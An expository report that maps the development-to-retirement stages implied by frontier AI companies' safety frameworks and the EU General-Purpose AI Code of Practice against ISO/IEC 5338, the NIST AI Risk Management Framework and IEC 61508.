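# The lifecycle stages assumed by frontier AI safety frameworks and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

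## What these documents are and how to find the stages they assume

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems usually did one job. Since 2023, the companies that build them have published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on the severe risks these models might pose. The main risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control. Companies typically commit to test their models for dangerous abilities, strengthen safeguards as those abilities grow, and hold a model back if its safeguards are inadequate. The European Union published a related document in July 2025, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which is backed by a law.

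Each of these duties applies at some point in a model's life. Promises to test "before deployment" or to pause training assume that there will be a deployment and a training run that someone can interrupt. Most of the documents don't list their stages, unlike ISO/IEC 5338, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and IEC 61508, which define a lifecycle explicitly. Readers have to infer the implicit lifecycle, which is the sequence of stages that the duties assume. This is useful mainly because it reveals gaps. For example, if a company tests its models only before public release, its own engineers may work with an untested model for months.

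### How a frontier model is made and used

Development begins with planning, when a company decides how large a model to train, on how many chips and for how long. It often extrapolates from smaller models to forecast what the large one will be able to do. Staff then prepare the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how teams collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. They can also make safety choices before training begins by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

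In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model, which is why the frameworks say so much about theft. Developers also save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, which they can test before the run ends.

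Post-training makes the resulting base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and reward it for good outputs (reinforcement learning). They usually alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone. A safety rule based only on the size of the pretraining run will therefore fail to account for a growing share of these gains.

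Testing for dangerous abilities is difficult because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to help. To learn what someone could get out of the model if they stole it or were determined to misuse it, testers use a version that does not refuse, give it tools, and sometimes fine-tune it for the task.

The company can then deploy the model internally or externally. Internal deployment means using the model for work inside the company, such as writing code or running experiments. External deployment means making it available to outsiders through an app, a programming interface or published weights, which no one can recall once they are out. The developer usually combines the model with other components into a system before deploying it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and filters. During operation,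 the developer watches how people use the system. The developer then modifies the model, often by fine-tuning it further without a new pretraining run. Eventually the company retires the model, which ends its use, and has to decide what happens to the weights.

These stages overlap, and outsiders see some of them much better than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the public and policymakers know particularly little about internally deployed systems.

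### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a research group. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later split off from that group. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is a commitment to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever the company's models' abilities outrun its safety procedures. Anthropic used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or from better algorithms.

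The policy was based on AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. AI Safety Levels rank models by how dangerous they are and do not set out the order in which work happens. Most later frameworks are similarly built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. This is probably a large part of why they lack an explicit lifecycle.

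OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023. Google DeepMind followed, so three companies had detailed policies by the AI Seoul Summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At that summit, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

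In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies undertake to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Assessment before deployment is therefore a firm commitment, while assessment before and during training is largely at the company's discretion. Belfield (2025) takes up the latter phrase in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* and considers what companies owe governments and the public at these earlier points. The commitments on stopping also apply before deployment, since companies are to develop a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, and "in the extreme" are not to develop it at all. The commitments don't list the stages of the lifecycle. The closest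 thing to a list is in the UK government's announcement, where the South Korean minister Lee Jong Ho spoke of a lifecycle of "design, development, deployment and use", which omits retirement.

Four more companies joined later. Of the twenty, twelve had published a framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. It listed two others, IBM and Samsung, as having published something narrower or more general.

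### What METR found about timing

METR has since extended its comparison to all twelve policies. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts their clauses by subject, and nine of the twelve address when evaluations take place.

The nine use different triggers for assessment. Some triggers are time intervals. Microsoft repeats a first-pass assessment at least every six months, and the South Korean internet company Naver aims for every three. Others are measured thresholds. Naver brings its assessment forward if performance has grown sixfold, and Magic, a developer of coding models, set its trigger at 50% accuracy on a programming benchmark at the end of a training run. Anthropic's policy at the time called for assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements.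 Other triggers are stages of development. Microsoft runs its assessment during pretraining, after it and before deployment, Amazon tests during training, before deployment and before major updates, and Meta starts with a first checkpoint. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their assessments mostly to deployments.

METR also recorded which policies set conditions for halting development and which set conditions for halting deployment. These findings are more interesting when read alongside those on timing.

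| Company | Timing of evaluations | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | yes | yes | yes |
| Magic | yes | yes | no |
| Naver, Amazon | yes | no | yes |
| NVIDIA | no | yes | no |
| xAI | no | no | yes |
| Cohere | no | no | no |

Only half of the policies have all three. NVIDIA's policy provides for pausing development, but METR found no schedule in it for the tests needed to decide when to pause. Naver's and Amazon's policies set conditions for holding back a release but not for halting a training run. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, Magic promises to evaluate its strongest models and put protective measures in place before public deployment, which another reader might well have counted as a condition for halting deployment.

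### The Code

Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Act binds providers whether or not they sign, but those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

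A company writes its own framework, chooses which risks to include and can rewrite it when it likes, but it cannot do that with the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's Senate Bill 53 has narrowed the difference between company frameworks and the Code by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

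### Reading a document for its stages

Five questions bring out the stages in documents as different as these.

1. What starts an assessment? The trigger may be a date, an amount of compute, a test score or an event such as the end of a training run.
2. What decision can stop the work? A point that a model may not pass until someone has judged the risk acceptable is a gate.
3. Which object do the duties govern: a model, a version of it, a system or a whole company? The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk and "not AI systems". Under California's law, by contrast, a developer sends the state a regular summary of the risks from internal use of all its frontier models, so that duty follows the company.
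4. When do the duties begin? If the first duty falls at a first checkpoint, planning and data preparation lie outside the document.
5. When do they end? Many clauses have a clear start and no end at all.

The answers then go onto a common list of ten stages: planning, data preparation, pretraining, post-training, testing, internal deployment, external deployment, operation, modification and retirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has six stages, from data collection to monitoring and updates. The ten-stage list adds planning, testing and retirement, separates internal from external deployment, and separates operation from modification. It omits building a model into a system because the third question already covers the difference between models and systems.

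For each stage a document has one of four coverage levels. A stage is *absent* if nothing in the text refers to it, and *mentioned* if the text refers to it without requiring an assessment. It is *assessed* if the company must carry out an assessment there, and *gated* if work may not go on without a decision. Take this invented clause:

> We will evaluate every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities when pretraining ends and again before public release. We will not release a model until our safety committee has approved the results. After release we will watch for misuse.

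The object of the clause is a model. The triggers are the end of pretraining, when duties begin, and an approaching release. The gate is the committee's approval. The clause sets no end point for the duties.

| Stage | Coverage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, data preparation | absent | no duty before pretraining ends |
| Pretraining | assessed | evaluation of the finished run |
| Post-training | absent | no duty attaches to it by name |
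| Testing | assessed | evaluation before release |
| Internal deployment | absent | staff may use the model without approval |
| External deployment | gated | no release without the committee's approval |
| Operation | mentioned | monitoring, but no required assessment of risk |
| Modification, retirement | absent | only "new" models fall under the clause |

In this report, an assessment belongs to the stage whose result it examines, and a gate belongs to the stage that cannot start or continue without the decision. Changing the wording so that the committee had to approve "any use" instead of release would gate internal deployment too. Gates can also come much earlier. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, gates the next round of training. Before a company scales up its leading model, it must write a safety case (a structured argument,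 backed by evidence, that a step is safe enough), and a third party must approve it.

Soft wording counts only as a mention on the four levels. For example, Naver's policy describes quarterly evaluation as a "goal". METR counts this as a timing clause, but here it is a mention because a goal is not a requirement. "Throughout the lifecycle" is also a mention, unless the company must also test at particular points.

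Lawyers interpret legal texts in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the Code's commitments by its ordinary wording, by the surrounding text and related law, and by its purpose. The first two are safer for finding stages, because these documents are all meant to limit risk from a model, and a reader could use that purpose to fill almost any gap in them.

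### What such a reading cannot establish

"Absent" means that a company has made no public commitment about a stage, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to. The company may still screen its training data carefully, or review every internal use of a new model, without publishing anything about it. The Seoul commitments expressly let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information.

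Naming a stage also doesn't prove that anything happens there. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study showing that companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Coverage levels don't measure quality either. A gate controlled by a committee that gives way easily may be worth less than a thorough test with no gate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closer to measuring quality by scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria each, though those scores also depend on what the companies have chosen to publish.

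## The stages in ISO/IEC 5338, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and IEC 61508

The three documents with an explicit lifecycle have different purposes. ISO/IEC 5338 is for people who engineer AI systems, and the NIST framework is for organisations that want to manage the risks of AI they build or buy. IEC 61508 is older than both and covers the electronics that keep dangerous equipment safe. None of them is specifically about frontier models, so they leave out some stages of a frontier model's lifecycle.

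### ISO/IEC 5338

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 5338 in December 2023. ISO's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), still listed this first edition as current in mid-2026. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024).

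ISO/IEC 5338 takes its eight stages from ISO/IEC 22989, a companion standard from 2022 that defines AI vocabulary. The table lists the main processes for each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Main processes |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Stakeholders weigh needs, requirements and risks, and decide whether to build an AI system or a conventional one | business analysis, stakeholder needs, system requirements |
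| Design and development | The team designs the system, prepares data and trains the model | AI data engineering, implementation, integration |
| Verification and validation | Testers check the model against its requirements and the system against its intended use | verification, validation |
| Deployment | The team moves the system into its working environment | transition |
| Operation and monitoring | The system delivers its service while staff look for anomalies | operation, maintenance |
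| Continuous validation | Staff test whether the model still performs well as conditions change | continuous validation |
| Re-evaluation | The organisation reconsiders its results and requirements | development and deployment processes, repeated |
| Retirement | The organisation ends the system's use and disposes of it | disposal |

ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338 differ on only one stage, continuous validation. ISO/IEC 22989 applies it only to systems that keep learning while in use. ISO/IEC 5338 drops that condition because a model that never changes can still perform worse when its input data changes. Some summaries omit the stage, including the seven-stage list from ISO 42001 Consultant, a guide for companies that want certification.

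In ISO/IEC 5338, a stage is a period of time, while a process is a kind of work with a purpose and expected results. The standard has 33 processes. Thirty come from two older standards on systems and software engineering, and three are new: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. The standard "does not prescribe a specific life cycle", and any process may run during more than one stage. For example, a company that predicts land prices does data engineering during design and development, when it gathers sales records to train its model. Because the market changes, the company has to keep collecting records while the model is in use, test the model on them, retrain it if necessary and retire the old data. An annex describes the same loop in a collection of AI projects, which went from preprocessing through training and evaluation to use, and then back to preprocessing.

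Earlier in the lifecycle, the team also returns to design and development if testing finds a problem. If continuous validation shows that a deployed model has drifted too far, maintenance staff retrain it or roll it back to an older version.

A company conforms to the standard by carrying out every process, activity and task, or by justifying and documenting each one it leaves out. It could therefore draw up a different set of stages and still conform. A note also allows stages to have entry and exit criteria (gates), but the company decides what they are.

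#### Training and testing

The standard covers training only briefly. Its implementation process has three machine learning activities, which are choosing an algorithm, training the model and tuning it. "Tuning" means searching for the best hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the developer chooses and training does not adjust. It does not mean fine-tuning as frontier developers use the term. The closest equivalent to that is what the standard calls transfer learning, in which a team trains an existing model further for "a slightly different use case". The standard describes transfer learning in a short paragraph, as a way to save effort.

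The testing clauses are more detailed. Nobody programs a trained model's behaviour line by line, so testers have to verify it statistically, preferably on data from a different source than the training data. To show why, the standard describes a model meant to recognise wolves in photographs that learned to detect snow instead, because all the wolf pictures were taken in winter.

One project in the annex has a proper gate. Its model finds defects in wind turbine blades by marking regions for people to inspect. The model goes into use only if, in a blind test, the marked regions contain at least 95% of the defects and make up no more than 20% of the blade regions.

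This gate stops models that perform too poorly, whereas capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks stop models that are too capable, at least until their safeguards are adequate. The same difference applies throughout the standard, because verification means checking a model against its specified requirements, and developers don't specify that a chatbot should be able to help with a bioweapon. A developer could follow the verification process faithfully and never look for that ability. The risk management process might lead the developer to look for it, since that process covers all risks associated with the system, but the standard refers readers elsewhere for the specifics.

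#### After deployment

ISO/IEC 5338 is strongest on the period after deployment. Under the standard, staff monitor data drift, where inputs no longer resemble the training data, and concept drift, where the right answer to the same input has changed. They keep a log, decide how often to test, and can set guard rails that limit the outputs or switch to a safer model. A system that learns continuously with no human involved should also roll back automatically at set thresholds. The organisation should report and assess all incidents, including system failures and data errors.

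The AI-specific guidance on retirement concerns data, which may need thorough disposal for security or privacy reasons but may also be subject to retention rules. Model weights are covered under configuration management, as items to store and track by version. The general disposal process presumably applies to them as part of the system, but the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards gives no specific instructions for disposing of them, even though they are the dangerous part of a frontier developer's system.

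### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. It is voluntary. Its lifecycle has six stages:

1. *Plan and design.* The organisation sets down the system's concept, objectives, assumptions and context.
2. *Collect and process data.* Staff gather, check and clean the data and document its characteristics.
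3. *Build and use model.* Developers create or choose algorithms and train the model.
4. *Verify and validate.* Testers check, calibrate and interpret the model's output.
5. *Deploy and use.* The organisation pilots the system, checks that it works with existing systems and complies with the rules, and finds out how users get on with it.
6. *Operate and monitor.* The organisation runs the system and keeps assessing its effects, intended or not.

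A more detailed version of the figure also has an entry for people who use the system or are affected by it. That entry describes who is involved more than when they are involved, so it does not count as a stage here.

NIST adapted this lifecycle from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but stressed testing throughout the lifecycle and made the context in which a system operates more general. The OECD had earlier used a coarser version with four phases, which Securiti's training course *Risk Management and the Lifecycle of AI* summarises. The first phase combined planning, data work and model building, and the other three were verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The OECD treated retirement as a decision that an organisation might take at any point during operation, which is probably why NIST's lifecycle has no retirement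 stage either.

The stages are only the background to NIST's framework. The main content is in four functions:

- *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture.
- *Map* establishes the context of a system and identifies its risks.
- *Measure* analyses and tracks those risks.
- *Manage* sets priorities among them and acts on them.

Each function breaks down into categories and then into outcomes that an organisation should achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions are not a checklist or necessarily "an ordered set of steps". Govern applies across the organisation, and the other three functions can apply to a system at any stage.

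The NIST framework's functions cover decommissioning and modification, which seem to be missing from its lifecycle. One outcome under Govern is that the organisation has procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely. Under Manage, someone must be responsible for switching off or replacing a system whose results don't match its intended use, and plans for monitoring a deployed system should include decommissioning and change management. The framework doesn't specify when these activities should happen, so an organisation can have a decommissioning procedure but no guidance on when to use it.

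The closest thing to a gate in the NIST framework is an outcome under the Manage function, which is a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". NIST says this involves weighing the system's risks against its benefits, and that AI may turn out to be the wrong solution. Because the decision covers development as well as deployment, it could in principle stop a training run. But the framework does not specify when to make the decision and sets no consequences for skipping it.

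By July 2026 NIST had announced on its website that it was revising version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework. The six stages and four functions come from that version, published in 2023.

### IEC 61508 and the reactor

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, if the cooling fails in a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, pressure builds up and the vessel may burst. A pressure cut-off uses a sensor, a small controller and a valve to shut off the supply of chemicals when the pressure gets too high. It is a matter of functional safety because it protects people only if it responds. A thick wall is not, because it protects people nearby without having to do anything.

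IEC 61508 is the general standard for such systems. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic (E/E/PE) systems. The IEC published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Some industries have built their own standards on it, such as IEC 61511 for chemical and other process plants. The sixteen phases below are from the 2010 edition, which Slovenia adopted as SIST's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2011). The reactor details are invented.

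1. *Concept.* The team studies the reactor, its surroundings and the laws that apply to it. What it learns goes into the next phase.
2. *Overall scope definition.* The team draws a boundary around the vessel, its feed pipe and its ordinary controls, which tells the analysts what to study.
3. *Hazard and risk analysis.* Analysts work out how the pressure could become dangerous, including through mistakes and sabotage, and how often. They hand over a list of hazards with estimates of risk.
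4. *Overall safety requirements.* The team turns each hazard into a function, such as "stop the feed above 10 bar", and states how dependable the function must be.
5. *Overall safety requirements allocation.* It shares these requirements out between the cut-off and other protective measures.
6. *Overall operation and maintenance planning.* Planners decide, for example, that technicians will test the valve every year. The plan waits for phase 14.
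7. *Overall safety validation planning.* They decide how to show that the finished protection works. This plan is for phase 13.
8. *Overall installation and commissioning planning.* They set the order of work on site, for phase 12.
9. *E/E/PE system safety requirements specification.* Engineers write a precise specification for the cut-off. The valve must close within two seconds, say.
10. *E/E/PE safety-related systems: realisation.* They design, build and test the hardware and software, each with a smaller lifecycle of its own, and deliver a finished cut-off.
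11. *Other risk reduction measures: specification and realisation.* Meanwhile another team supplies a mechanical relief valve that opens under excess pressure.
12. *Overall installation and commissioning.* Technicians install everything at the plant and record what they did.
13. *Overall safety validation.* The team tests the installed protection against the requirements from phase 4. If it passes, the plant can start.
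14. *Overall operation, maintenance and repair.* Operators run the plant, test the cut-off and log every failure and every time it had to act. The log shows whether the estimates from phase 3 were realistic.
15. *Overall modification and retrofit.* Engineers analyse the effects of a proposed change and return to whichever earlier phase it affects.
16. *Decommissioning or disposal.* Before removing the cut-off, they check that nothing still depends on it, such as a second reactor that shares its sensor.

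Plant owners usually carry out the first five phases with outside experts, according to ISA, a professional society for automation engineers. Other companies may supply the equipment, so the standard requires each completed phase to produce enough documentation for later phases to rely on. Companies may use their own lifecycle, but they must still meet the objectives of every phase. The functional safety consultancy exida describes the sixteen steps as an example and groups them into analysis, realisation and operation.

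#### How dependable the cut-off must be

Phases 3 to 5 involve some arithmetic. Suppose that without protection the pressure would become dangerous once in 10 years, and that the company will accept a burst vessel once in 20,000 years. It then has to reduce the risk by a factor of

(1/10) ÷ (1/20,000) = 2,000.

If the relief valve works nine times out of ten, it reduces the risk by a factor of 10. The cut-off must provide the remaining factor of 200, so it may fail on at most one demand in 200, or 0.5%. That requires safety integrity level 2, the second of the standard's four levels, which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands for systems that rarely have to act. The standard doesn't allow anyone to claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands for a single system.

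Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the cut-off and the relief valve fail independently. If a sticky residue can block the sensor and the relief valve at once, the true reduction is much smaller than 2,000.

Failure rates like these work well for parts that wear out but badly for design mistakes, which include all software bugs. The IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of such faults. It therefore prescribes methods of working, and a company that meets all the requirements for a given level may claim the corresponding failure rate. The undesirable behaviour of a trained AI model is much more like a design mistake than a worn-out part, so an AI developer could not simply use the same calculations.

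#### Where a change sends the work back

The phase the team must return to depends on what the modification affects. If the company switches to a more reactive chemical, the old hazard analysis no longer holds and work restarts at phase 3. A new type of sensor with different software might only require a return to phase 9 or 10. In both cases the team must repeat all the later phases, including validation. Replacing a broken sensor with an identical one is a repair and stays within phase 14.

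ISO/IEC 5338 allows teams to return to earlier lifecycle stages. IEC 61508 requires them to do so when they change a system, and to get authorisation before making the change. Modification is therefore a gated stage on the coverage levels used here.

Two further, unnumbered activities accompany the phases: verification and functional safety assessment. Verification checks the output of each phase before others rely on it. In a functional safety assessment, people with some independence from the project judge whether it has achieved functional safety. They must be more independent when the possible consequences are more serious, and for the most serious they must belong to a separate organisation.

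The safety lifecycle in IEC 61508 covers protective systems, such as a reactor's cut-off, rather than the reactor itself. *Controlling Risks* (2012), a USPAS course for particle accelerator engineers, quotes the definition, under which the lifecycle starts with a project's concept phase and ends when all the protective systems are out of use. In a frontier AI company, the filters and monitors around a model correspond most closely to the cut-off, and the model itself is more like the reactor. This somewhat limits the comparison between the standard's lifecycle and a model's, though the standard's early phases do require a thorough study of the source of danger.

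#### The third edition and AI

A third edition of IEC 61508 is almost ready. The final vote on Part 1, which contains the lifecycle, closed on 13 November 2026, though IEC's entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The earlier voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps all sixteen phases and their names. It adds requirements on audits and the independence of assessors, and suggests a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity.

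The draft also addresses AI in the standard's scope for the first time, dividing software into three technology classes. Roughly speaking, engineers can fully apply existing functional safety methods to class I. Those methods are insufficient for class II, but other methods can compensate. Nobody has adequate methods for class III. The draft applies to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety that was still in preparation when the IEC circulated the draft. The draft excludes class III software, although the standard can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

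A frontier model would most likely fall into class III, since its developers can neither fully specify its behaviour in advance nor trace it through billions of weights. The new edition will probably not allow certification of a frontier model as a safety system, but its lifecycle is still useful for comparison.

### The three lifecycles on the common stage list

The next table maps the three standards to the ten common stages. If a standard covers the work of a stage but has no separate stage for it, the entry describes what the standard has instead.

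| Common stage | ISO/IEC 5338 | NIST framework | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | inception | plan and design | phases 1 to 9 |
| Data preparation | AI data engineering, within design and development | collect and process data | absent |
| Pretraining | no separate stage; one "model training" activity | no separate stage; part of build and use model | absent; phase 10 is building without training |
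| Post-training | no separate stage; transfer learning is closest | no separate stage; part of build and use model | absent |
| Testing | verification and validation | verify and validate | within phase 10, then phase 13 |
| Internal deployment | absent | absent; a pilot is closest | absent |
| External deployment | deployment, whoever the users are | deploy and use, whoever the users are | phase 12, installation at the plant |
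| Operation | operation and monitoring; continuous validation | operate and monitor | phase 14 |
| Modification | re-evaluation; maintenance process | no stage; change management under Manage | phase 15 |
| Retirement | retirement | no stage; decommissioning under Govern and Manage | phase 16 |

IEC 61508 has the most detailed planning and the firmest rules on change, but nothing on training, because engineers write the software in a cut-off rather than train it. It also orders the stages differently, putting overall validation after installation, because engineers can confirm that the protection works only once the plant is complete. The NIST framework has a stage for data but none for modification or retirement. ISO/IEC 5338 comes closest to the full list.

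ISO/IEC 5338, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and IEC 61508 do not separate pretraining from post-training. They were mostly written for models trained for one task. A typical requirement in ISO/IEC 5338 is that a model should tell cats from dogs in 90% of daytime photographs. There is little reason to test such a model partway through training. But a frontier model is already capable, and possibly dangerous, when pretraining ends. ISO/IEC 5338 allows processes to run at any stage, so a team could test the model then, but the standard does not specifically call for a test at that point.

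The standard offers a partial workaround by allowing different organisations to own different stages. A company that buys a base model and trains it further could treat the purchase as one step, with its own acceptance checks, and the further training as another. This doesn't help much when the same company develops the base model and trains it further.

Internal deployment is the larger omission. ISO/IEC 5338 mentions proof-of-concept projects and NIST mentions pilots, but both are trials to see whether a system is worth using. Neither document distinguishes use by the developer's own staff from use by outsiders once real work begins. The distinction hardly matters for most products. A pressure cut-off, for example, neither protects nor endangers anyone until it is installed, and its makers have no use for it themselves. The distinction matters more for a frontier model because it can start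 writing its developer's code as soon as someone gives it access.

IEC 61508 does have a rule that could fill the gap. Assessors may choose when to carry out functional safety assessments, but they must carry out one before the hazards identified in the analysis are present. At the reactor, that means before the first chemicals go in. For a model that can break into computer networks, the rule would require an assessment before employees first connect the model to a network, even if the public release were months away.

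## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code's Safety and Security chapter refers repeatedly to the "entire model lifecycle" but never lists its stages. Most of the information needed to work them out is in the chapter's ten commitments, and the rest is in the AI Act and in guidelines that the European Commission published eight days after the Code.

### What the AI Act requires

The chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication).

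A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 sets continuing duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance.

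A provider can argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the risks they address still need ongoing management.

The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the *Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the threshold up to date.

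### Where the lifecycle begins, and what counts as one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the lifecycle at the beginning of the large pretraining run. Planning, smaller experimental runs and most data preparation come before that point. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

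Everything the provider later does with the results of that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers often derive models from one another, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. For example, they compress a model's weights, merge the weights of several models, or train a small model on a large one's outputs.

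Compute used in later training also counts toward the threshold. A model pretrained with 9×10^24 operations is below it, but another 2×10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later would take the model over. The Commission therefore expects providers to keep tracking compute after release.

Second, a model is legally released only once. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a provider supplies the model in the EU, whether through a programming interface, a download or a physical copy. A duty to assess a model "before placing it on the market" would not cover any later version, so the Code needs separate rules for updates.

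Different rules apply if another company modifies the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. For a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, a third is about 1.7×10^25. The original provider could use twice that much compute for further training, and the result would still count as the same model.

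Few current modifications are likely to use one third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog. It also reports that some institutions have quickly changed what a model can do by fine-tuning it on fairly small datasets. Someone who downloads published weights and trains away the model's refusals needs very little compute, so they would probably not become a provider. The original developer has to anticipate such changes before publishing the weights.

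### The ten commitments

| Commitment | What signatories do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | write, follow and update a safety framework | within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release; review at least every 12 months |
| 2. Risk identification | list the model's systemic risks and write scenarios for them | in each full assessment |
| 3. Risk analysis | test the model, estimate its risks and monitor it after release | in each full assessment; monitoring from release to retirement |
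| 4. Risk acceptance | judge whether the risks are acceptable and decide whether to proceed | before proceeding with development, release or use |
| 5. Safety mitigations | add safeguards such as filters, refusals and staged access | entire lifecycle |
| 6. Security mitigations | protect weights and infrastructure | until the weights are public or securely deleted |
| 7. Model Report | explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | by release, after material changes and generally every six months |
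| 8. Responsibilities | assign people and resources to manage risk | no set time |
| 9. Serious incidents | track, investigate and report them | entire lifecycle; first report within 2 to 15 days |
| 10. Documentation | keep records and publish summaries where necessary | keep the main records for ten years after release |

The framework in Commitment 1 can be a company's existing policy or a separate document, such as the one OpenAI wrote for the Code. It must include a forecast of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any of its current ones.

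In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on Commitment 8, which divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The head of research or product can have ownership, but whoever supports and monitors the process must not also run the business that creates the risk. The chapter does not specify who decides whether to proceed with a model, and the Model Report only has to describe how the company reached that decision.

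### Trigger points and full assessments

Signatories run lighter evaluations along the entire lifecycle "at appropriate trigger points". The chapter gives six examples of what can define a trigger point:

- time
- training compute
- stages of development
- user access
- inference compute, meaning the computation a model uses to produce its answers
- affordances, such as the tools and systems a model can reach

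A company might run automated tests after every 10^25 training operations, at the end of pretraining, when staff first get access, and whenever it connects the model to a new tool. It could also choose far fewer testing points, as long as it describes and justifies them in its framework. These lighter evaluations don't have to meet the chapter's quality standards for testing. If they raise concerns, the company must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

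A full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk through testing, modelling and an estimate of probability and severity.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
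4. If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and starts again.

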